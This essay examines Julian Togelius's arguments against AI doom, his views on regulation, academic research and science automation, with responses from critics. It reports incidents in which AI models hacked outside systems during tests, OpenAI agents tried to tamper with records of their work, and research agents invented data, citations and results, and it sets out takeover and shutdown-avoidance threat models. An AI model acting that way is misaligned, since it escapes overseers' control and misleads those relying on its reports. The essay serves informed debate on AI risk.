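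The argument is ridiculous when made about Elden Ring, and Togelius asks why it is any better when made about AI. One answer is that Elden Ring isn't AI. He replies that "AI" is only the name of a research field, and that a chatbot, an image generator and a Go program have little in common beyond one basic mathematical method. Another answer is that people should worry about software that has goals, modifies itself and spreads. He replies that no AI system he knew of did this any more than Elden Ring did, while computer viruses had been spreading and changing themselves for decades.

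That leaves future systems that are "intelligent", a term he calls a "weasel word". He thinks many doom arguments use "intelligence" for both a property A that a system has and a property B that is said to be dangerous. A might be a high score on a programming test, and B the ability to seize power. Philosophers call this equivocation, where an argument seems to work only because a word changes its meaning partway through.

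So he asks people to make the argument without the word. They would have to say which systems can improve themselves and by how much, which ones "want" anything, how these systems could take over the world, and why society would be so easy to destroy. He doubts anyone could do this citing only abilities seen in actual software.

Togelius also tries to picture an intelligence far above the human level by imagining the smartest person you know thinking ten times as fast, with ten times the long-term memory. He expects this person to do brilliantly on an IQ test and probably be a very good programmer, but sees nothing that would let them take over the world. "That's not how society works," he writes, and the most powerful people are not the ones with the highest IQs.

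The Elden Ring parody works against anyone who fears software because it is complicated, connected to the internet and full of violent text. It doesn't answer serious doom arguments, which are about what a system can do. Elden Ring can't write a program, find a flaw in someone else's program or talk a person into anything, and nobody expects an update to give it those abilities.

A different problem with the thought experiment is that it considers one person, whereas people can copy software. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on research that takes a person a working day. That makes OpenAI's capacity equivalent to 20 million researchers, though the figure could be about ten times too high or too low. It also assumes that an expert-level system would need no more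 computing power to run than current ones. Twenty million expert researchers might duplicate much of each other's work, but they would still be very different from one fast thinker.

### How did people respond?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who is also sceptical of claims about AGI, recommended the post and Togelius's summary on Twitter, calling them "excellent" on why AI "doomerism" is ill-conceived (Mitchell, 2023). The technology site BGR covered the post in *AI Researcher Says AI Threat To Humanity's Existence Is 'Ridiculous'* and concluded that for Togelius "there isn't any reason to fear AI". This overstates his view, since he had written that society might need new ways to deal with impersonation, hidden biases and masses of machine-generated nonsense, and that talk of doom was drawing attention away from such problems.

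No prominent critic seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but some of the main arguments on the other side already address his complaint. In the 2010 paper that Togelius admired, Chalmers restated the intelligence explosion argument without assuming that general intelligence exists. His version requires an ability that helps create systems with more of that same ability, such as skill at designing AI, and it requires other important abilities to increase along with it. These abilities correspond to Togelius's A and B, but Chalmers states the link between them as an explicit premise that people can dispute.

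Bostrom listed separate abilities that would make a machine powerful, including strategy, persuasion, hacking and technological research. He also argued that a highly capable system could have almost any goal, and that most goals give it a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, is more certain about the outcome. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says its research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

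The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks the focus on machines escaping control is a mistake. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the danger lies in the power superhuman AI would give to whoever uses it. A deep understanding of nature leads to both benefits and weapons, as quantum mechanics did. Bostrom's "vulnerable world" hypothesis is that some technology may be cheap, easy to make and capable of ending humanity. If so, superhuman AI might find it much sooner than people would, and a single group of fanatics could use it. Safeguards on one company's model wouldn't solve this, because other people could build models without them.

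This version doesn't need a machine with its own desires, so the claim in Togelius's book that agentic systems are a choice doesn't answer it. Nielsen also doubts that people will choose to do without such systems, because they are profitable. He thinks the best sceptical reply is that institutions will deal with new dangers as they appear, as they usually have, though he worries that AI will improve too quickly for that. But he assumes superhuman AI from the start, and he admits the case is still at the "toy model stage". Two years earlier, in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he wrote that the arguments on both sides "aren't very good".

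### The argument without the word "intelligence"

It's possible to do what Togelius asked and state the doom argument in terms of abilities:

1. AI systems do more and more of the work of improving AI, so AI improves faster and faster.
2. They become better than people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, planning and inventing technology.
3. Some of them do harmful things that their developers did not intend.
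4. People fail to notice or stop them in time.
5. Humanity dies out, or civilisation collapses permanently.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

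Other companies' results are mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, and about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

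Epoch AI tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

So AI is speeding up AI research in at least some places, which Togelius's posts gave little reason to expect. This isn't yet an explosion, in which the speed-up itself would keep growing. A company that goes from one year's progress per year to two, and stays there, is improving quickly but at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues write that the gains from automation have not reached the level needed for an explosion.

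AI abilities are still very uneven, including on tasks that bring power. Models can break into computer systems, but the best ones can't reliably finish commercial video games. There is much less evidence about long-term planning in the real world, where opponents react and nobody checks whether a decision was right.

During tests in 2026, models from several companies took unintended actions on real outside systems. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases involving its own models and judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. In a separate incident at OpenAI, agents did try to tamper with the records of their work, according to Chan and colleagues.

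Hattiangadi and colleagues object to saying that OpenAI's models have "gone rogue". They say the models have no intentions and were reward hacking, which means completing a task in a way nobody wanted. They argue that even a Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, can do that, and that OpenAI is responsible.

They may be right about intentions and responsibility, but the doom argument doesn't depend on either. A fire has no intentions and is still dangerous. A Roomba's mistakes are harmless because it can't do much, so the comparison suggests that the same fault would be more serious in a more capable system. Hattiangadi and colleagues even say that OpenAI should have known its models were likely to behave in undesirable ways. However, pursuing an assigned task recklessly is very different from planning to take control.

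**Failure to stop them.** People did stop these incidents. Chan and colleagues warn that recent models have become harder to oversee, and they predict that more capable ones might keep running outside their developers' computers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

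Nobody has shown that these abilities lead to extinction. Togelius's pencil argument can be extended to this question, although he didn't do so himself. An AI that killed everyone would also lose the miners, engineers and power-station workers who keep its computers running. It would have to replace them with robots first or be indifferent to its own survival. Nielsen's scenario avoids this difficulty, because a human fanatic with a terrible weapon may not care what happens afterwards. But it requires that a suitable weapon exist, which is also unproved.

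This kind of uncertainty doesn't make the subject unimportant. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) points out that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives on average.

### What remains of his argument?

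Several of Togelius's statements about software were reasonable when he made them but have aged badly:

| Statement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No AI system can design itself from scratch (2020) | Still true, though AI now does much of the work on its successors |
| AI systems don't have goals in any way that Elden Ring doesn't (2023) | Out of date: agents pursue goals that people set, over many steps, on real computers |
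| It's unclear whether a language model that trains on its own output gets better at anything worrying (2023) | Out of date for programming, where models learn from attempts that a computer can check |

His demand for evidence from "actual software" was always too strict, because it would rule out warnings about anything new. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. Nobody could have shown Leahy a working bomb then. But physicists had a detailed theory of how the bomb would work, and there is no comparable theory of how AI would cause extinction.

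The charge of equivocation is still a good one. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and taking over the world isn't one. Anyone who treats progress on those tasks as progress towards taking over the world, because both require "intelligence", is making the mistake Togelius described. Sebastian Benthall, another critic of the debate, makes a similar complaint about the word "AI". In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026), he writes that risk analysis has to begin with a definite hazard, and that "AI" is too imprecise to be one.

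However, the charge doesn't apply to someone who argues for the link between the two kinds of ability, as Chalmers did. The disagreement is then over how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to messy real-world situations. The 2026 incidents are some evidence that it does, at least for hacking, though the models' trouble with unfamiliar games suggests that it carries over slowly.

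## What does he want done about AI?

Togelius wants governments to regulate how people use AI models, not the models themselves. He argued for this in *AI safety regulation threatens our digital freedoms*, posted on 1 November 2023, two days after President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Since then he has grown more worried that AI will take over work people find meaningful, above all science, and has started to suggest laws himself.

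### Would AI laws mean watching people's computers?

Togelius denies that AI threatens humanity, but in the essay he considers what it would take to prevent such a threat by law. He starts with the common comparison to nuclear weapons. Treaties can control them because building one takes uranium, special centrifuges, billions of dollars and thousands of people, all of which are hard to hide. Bombs also have no other practical use, so the world loses little by restricting them. Togelius thinks AI is different in both respects.

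Togelius argues that AI is a collection of methods, and that today's methods rely on arithmetic any computer can do. If a law restricts one method, researchers will get the same results with another, for example by replacing transformers (the networks behind current language models) with older recurrent networks. If it restricts models with more than a certain number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, developers could use many small models that communicate, or keep the information in ordinary databases. A law that prevented all these workarounds would have to cover whatever people compute on their laptops and phones, and some agency would have to monitor it. Togelius says this monitoring would make the Stasi, the East German secret police, blush. He would rather treat "freedom to compute" as part of free speech and ban any attempt to regulate large models. Laws could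 still cover products, such as software for credit scoring or cancer diagnosis.

The argument moves too quickly from what a home computer can do in principle to what it can do in practice. A powerful home computer performs roughly 10^14 operations a second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which would take the home computer about 3,000 years. A million of them could finish in little more than a day if they worked together perfectly, but home internet connections are far too slow for that, and a project with a million participants would be hard to keep secret.

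Companies use data centres instead. The largest in operation, Colossus 2, has an estimated 946 megawatts of power for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is about what a million powerful home computers would draw, and a site that size is at least as hard to hide as a uranium plant. Togelius's own 2020 argument against an intelligence explosion relied on bottlenecks such as the small number of companies that can make modern processors. Similar bottlenecks make nuclear treaties enforceable. In *Making AI Political* (2025), Togelius wrote that a handful of companies in the United States and China develop the most powerful models.

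The AI Act's model rules apply to those companies. Providers of general-purpose models have to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Enforcing these rules doesn't require searching anyone's laptop. The threshold is also based on the number of operations rather than the method, so a developer can't avoid it by switching to recurrent networks.

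Togelius's claim that technical thresholds will go out of date is better supported. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10^26 operations to train. A 2025 California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so those Claude models fall outside the definition.

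Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after, well below the EU's threshold. The Commission can change that threshold or designate a model for other reasons, such as its abilities. Regulators would have to work hard to keep up, but they still wouldn't need to monitor personal computers.

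Open-weight models are a harder problem. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned, so anyone can download the model, run it and change it. In *Mandatory open-sourcing*, from August 2025, Togelius estimated that the best open models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones. With such a short gap, a law that restricted a dangerous ability to a few companies would gain only months unless it also stopped others from publishing models with the same ability. Once people have downloaded a model, a government would need the kind of monitoring that Togelius fears to stop them from running it. His argument is therefore a good reason not to try to contain models after release, but it does little to show that governments shouldn't require tests before release.

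Regulating only products would also leave a gap. The models that broke into outside systems in 2026 did so during their developers' own tests, with no product involved. Hattiangadi and colleagues, including Togelius, blame OpenAI for its incident because it trained its models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left the models running for weeks with inadequate supervision. If they're right, the obvious remedy is a rule about how companies train and test models, the kind of rule Togelius wanted to ban in 2023.

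The same article calls the race to build AGI a bigger threat than AGI itself, because of the race's effect on the climate. It gives a forecast that AI will account for 3% of global energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the extra demand. Rules on credit scoring would not address that either. The AI Act may have a similar gap. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers the tests that went wrong, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

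Togelius, who has commercial interests of his own, suspects that some AI companies promote fears of extinction because regulation would shut out their competitors.

### What can a university lab still do?

The dominance of a few companies is also a problem for Togelius's own profession. *Choose Your Weapon* (Togelius and Yannakakis, 2023) offers "survival strategies for depressed AI academics". It came out in April 2023 and appeared in *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, the following year. A decade before the essay came out, a researcher with a good desktop computer could compete with anyone, but by 2023 the most impressive results came from enormous networks that no university could afford to train. The two professors admired this work but asked, "how could we possibly keep up?"

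Their list starts with giving up, meaning continuing to do research but no longer expecting it to have much impact. A lab can also try to scale up, perhaps with rented computers, or scale down and study a small version of a big problem, such as a simple maze instead of a realistic 3D world. It can adapt models that companies have already trained, or study how they work. It can also use reinforcement learning, in which a program generates its own data by trial and error and so doesn't need a huge dataset, or work with very small models that don't need huge computers.

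Togelius and Yannakakis also suggest that academics avoid competition by choosing a specialised field, working on problems that few people care about yet, trying ideas that shouldn't work, or taking on subjects that a company would avoid for fear of bad publicity. Their last suggestions are to start a company, or to collaborate with a big one or join it. They also ask companies to share more of their models and code, and universities to reward riskier research.

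The advice to adapt and analyse existing models has held up best, because academics can now download models that are only months behind the best. Reinforcement learning is no longer much of a way to avoid competing with the big companies, since they now use it heavily to train models on programming and mathematics. Working on a neglected problem also offers less protection than it did, because although companies may still ignore the problem, anyone with an AI agent can now produce a competent paper about it.

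### Should AI do science?

That last change troubles Togelius more than the shortage of computers did. In December 2025 he attended a panel on AI for science at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The panelists discussed replacing humans at every stage of research, and he stood up and told them that what they were doing was evil. He said that the room was full of young people who loved research and that the panelists wanted to take it away from them.

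Togelius explained himself the next day in *Please, don't automate science!* He opposes "strong science automation", which would make people redundant, but not "weak science automation", in which they keep important roles. He thinks adding to human knowledge is the most meaningful thing people can do, and he would apply the same argument to art, music and game design.

A panelist asked Togelius whether he would really put the joy of doing science ahead of a cure for cancer. He answered that people will cure cancer eventually, and that a faster cure isn't worth it if humans can never do science again. This is the hardest part of his position to accept. Cancer kills about ten million people a year, so even a short delay could mean a great many deaths, and patients would bear that harm so that researchers could keep their vocation. His argument that humans should remain in charge of their own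 progress is stronger, because that matters to patients too. But people could stay in charge of what science is for without doing all of it themselves.

Other people at the conference told him that automation was coming anyway, like a train. He called this cowardly and replied that automation is a truck, "and we'd better grab the steering wheel". One panelist suggested that humans could carry on with science as a hobby, just as they still play chess although computers play it better. Togelius loves games but doesn't think playing them is as meaningful as advancing knowledge. The comparison also fails because a computer's skill at chess doesn't make a game between two people less worth playing, but a discovery is no longer new once a computer has made it.

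To those who said there would always be room for humans, he replied that he hoped they were right. Some evidence supported them. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) describes a study in which Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues gave two automated research systems data containing deliberate errors. One system sometimes reported 100% accuracy, which the errors made impossible. Both sometimes seemed to invent data and then report that they had used the original. But an AI system called Carl wrote four conference papers, with varying amounts of human help, and reviewers who didn't know an AI had written them accepted three.

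### A paper in an hour

In May 2026 Togelius tried this himself and described it in *Where we're at*, a message to two mailing lists for games researchers (Togelius, 2026). He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for a complete paper in the style of himself and Yannakakis. His single prompt told it to come up with the idea, write the code, run the experiments and not interrupt him, and it finished in about an hour.

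He found the resulting paper boring and a little thin, but technically "fine, I guess", and saw no major errors. He thought it had a decent chance of acceptance at any of three games conferences, and asked his colleagues to correct him if he was wrong. He pointed out that anyone with a $20 subscription could produce a hundred such papers before the next deadline.

Peter Mawhorter, another games researcher, replied with a list of 18 serious faults, and then revealed that he had made most of them up. By his own account, 11 were inventions, six were real and he didn't know about the remaining one. The real ones were:

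- The discussion described results that one of the paper's own figures contradicted.
- Some p-values, which express how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect, were close to impossible given the reported data.
- The paper didn't give exact p-values or correct for having run at least nine tests.
- It justified itself by attacking a view that nobody held.
- It cited an article that doesn't exist.
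- The research log contained made-up and contradictory statements.

The invented faults included word-for-word plagiarism and a bug that made the code find routes where there were none. Mawhorter chose faults that AI-written work could easily contain, so that readers would see how much there was to check. He argued that no author could check all of it in a hundred papers, so anyone who submitted that many would be leaving the checking to the reviewers.

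After only a quick look, he thought that three of the real faults were each enough for rejection. Togelius, an expert on the subject, had missed them, so calling the paper "technically fine" was too generous. The danger to conferences is no smaller, because a tired reviewer could easily miss them too.

Togelius preferred to end anonymous submission, so that authors would have to answer for everything they sent in. Mawhorter suggested limiting the number of papers per author and temporarily banning anyone who submitted invented references. Daniele Loiacono doubted that anonymity was the main issue and blamed a system that rewards researchers for quantity. Tómas Philip Rúnarsson proposed accepting short abstracts and making authors defend their ideas in a talk.

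STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying several of these ideas. Authors may use AI and may submit at most five papers to the 2027 edition. Submissions are public and name their authors, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work, according to the programme committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. There might have been even more under the old rules. Still, the increase casts doubt on Togelius's belief that names would make flooding "practically impossible".

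Seeing authors' names can also bias reviewers towards famous authors and top universities, as Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found in a 2017 experiment at a computer science conference. That bias would hurt newcomers most, and Togelius prides himself on his field's openness to them.

### What does he tell young researchers?

By November, Togelius rated AI agents more highly. In *Advice for young researchers* he writes that an agent can take a research idea, or think of one itself, and return a paper that is "fairly solid but also quite boring". In his experience, the experimental statistics are good and the writing is terrible. Such a paper used to be a respectable first publication for a PhD student. He expects agents to be much better at designing and running research within a year, but he's less sure that their writing will improve.

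He advises against handing over work to agents "as often as possible". Researchers who do so build up what he calls understanding debt. Their agents have done so much that the researchers no longer know what is going on, and they give worse instructions as a result. He admits he has half-finished projects that he will probably never publish, because he isn't ready to do the work of understanding them. He tells students to write at least the first draft of a paper themselves and then let agents criticise and polish it. He also recommends plenty of reading and writing offline before instructing an agent. In his own classes, where everyone has the same tools, the students who turn in the best work usually understand it best.

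Togelius expects technical PhDs to become more like art school, where students develop a personal style and taste in questions and can leave some of the craft to others. Senior professors already work this way, with students and postdocs doing most of the practical work. But those professors learned the craft first, and Togelius himself says that implementing an algorithm gives people an understanding they can't get by having an agent do it. If beginners leave the craft to agents, it's not clear how they would acquire the judgement he wants them to have. He could reply that they should still do some of it by hand, as his advice implies, but that would take discipline when other students can publish faster by leaving it to agents.

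### Can society steer AI without restricting it?

In 2023 Togelius thought it "worth sacrificing almost anything" to keep the authorities from monitoring personal computing. Two years later he wrote that human agency "must be safeguarded at almost any cost". If protecting one means giving up some of the other, he will have to compromise. He also admits that he doesn't know exactly how to get tools that help people without replacing them.

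His distinction between a technology and its uses partly resolves the conflict. In *Making AI Political*, Togelius suggests requiring human decision-makers in certain roles, holding them responsible for the outcome, and licensing them to ensure they understand what they oversee. He lists the 2023 essay as further reading, so he evidently thinks the two pieces are compatible. They are compatible when a city council decides on a planning permit, because lawmakers can specify who has to sign it.

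His ideas about open models are harder to reconcile with the earlier essay. *Mandatory open-sourcing* is a thought experiment in which any model that costs more than about a million dollars to train must be free for everyone to download. Companies would then have little reason to spend billions on getting ahead, so development would slow. Togelius expected most companies to comply, since a secret model can't easily earn money, and he suggested stricter liability for closed models as another way to achieve the same effect. By December 2025 he was writing that "we may want to legislate" for strong models to be open. This would regulate models above a size threshold, an approach he had called hopeless in 2023, though he thinks it could work without anyone monitoring home computers. It would also make AI harder to steer, because no company or government could withdraw a model that everyone already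 had.

Science is the most difficult case. A law against strong automation would have to distinguish a researcher who uses an agent from an agent that has replaced one, and the difference may be visible only on the researcher's own computer. Even without a law, universities and conferences can ask people to explain their work in person. But a company that wants a new drug doesn't need a conference to accept its paper. If companies automated their laboratories while universities kept human scientists so that people still had meaningful work, academic research could become a hobby, an outcome Togelius rejected at NeurIPS.

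He doesn't think AI has to be superintelligent to do this kind of harm. According to NYU's *AGI's ETA*, a notice about a press feature, he calls AGI a convenient fiction and sees a greater risk in society outsourcing so much of its thinking that it leaves "very little room for human excellence". People could bring that about voluntarily, one task at a time, without breaking any rules. In an August 2025 essay on science fiction, he put his hopes in culture as well as law, and wrote that society had barely begun to work out which uses of AI are fine, which are forbidden and which are merely "incredibly gauche".
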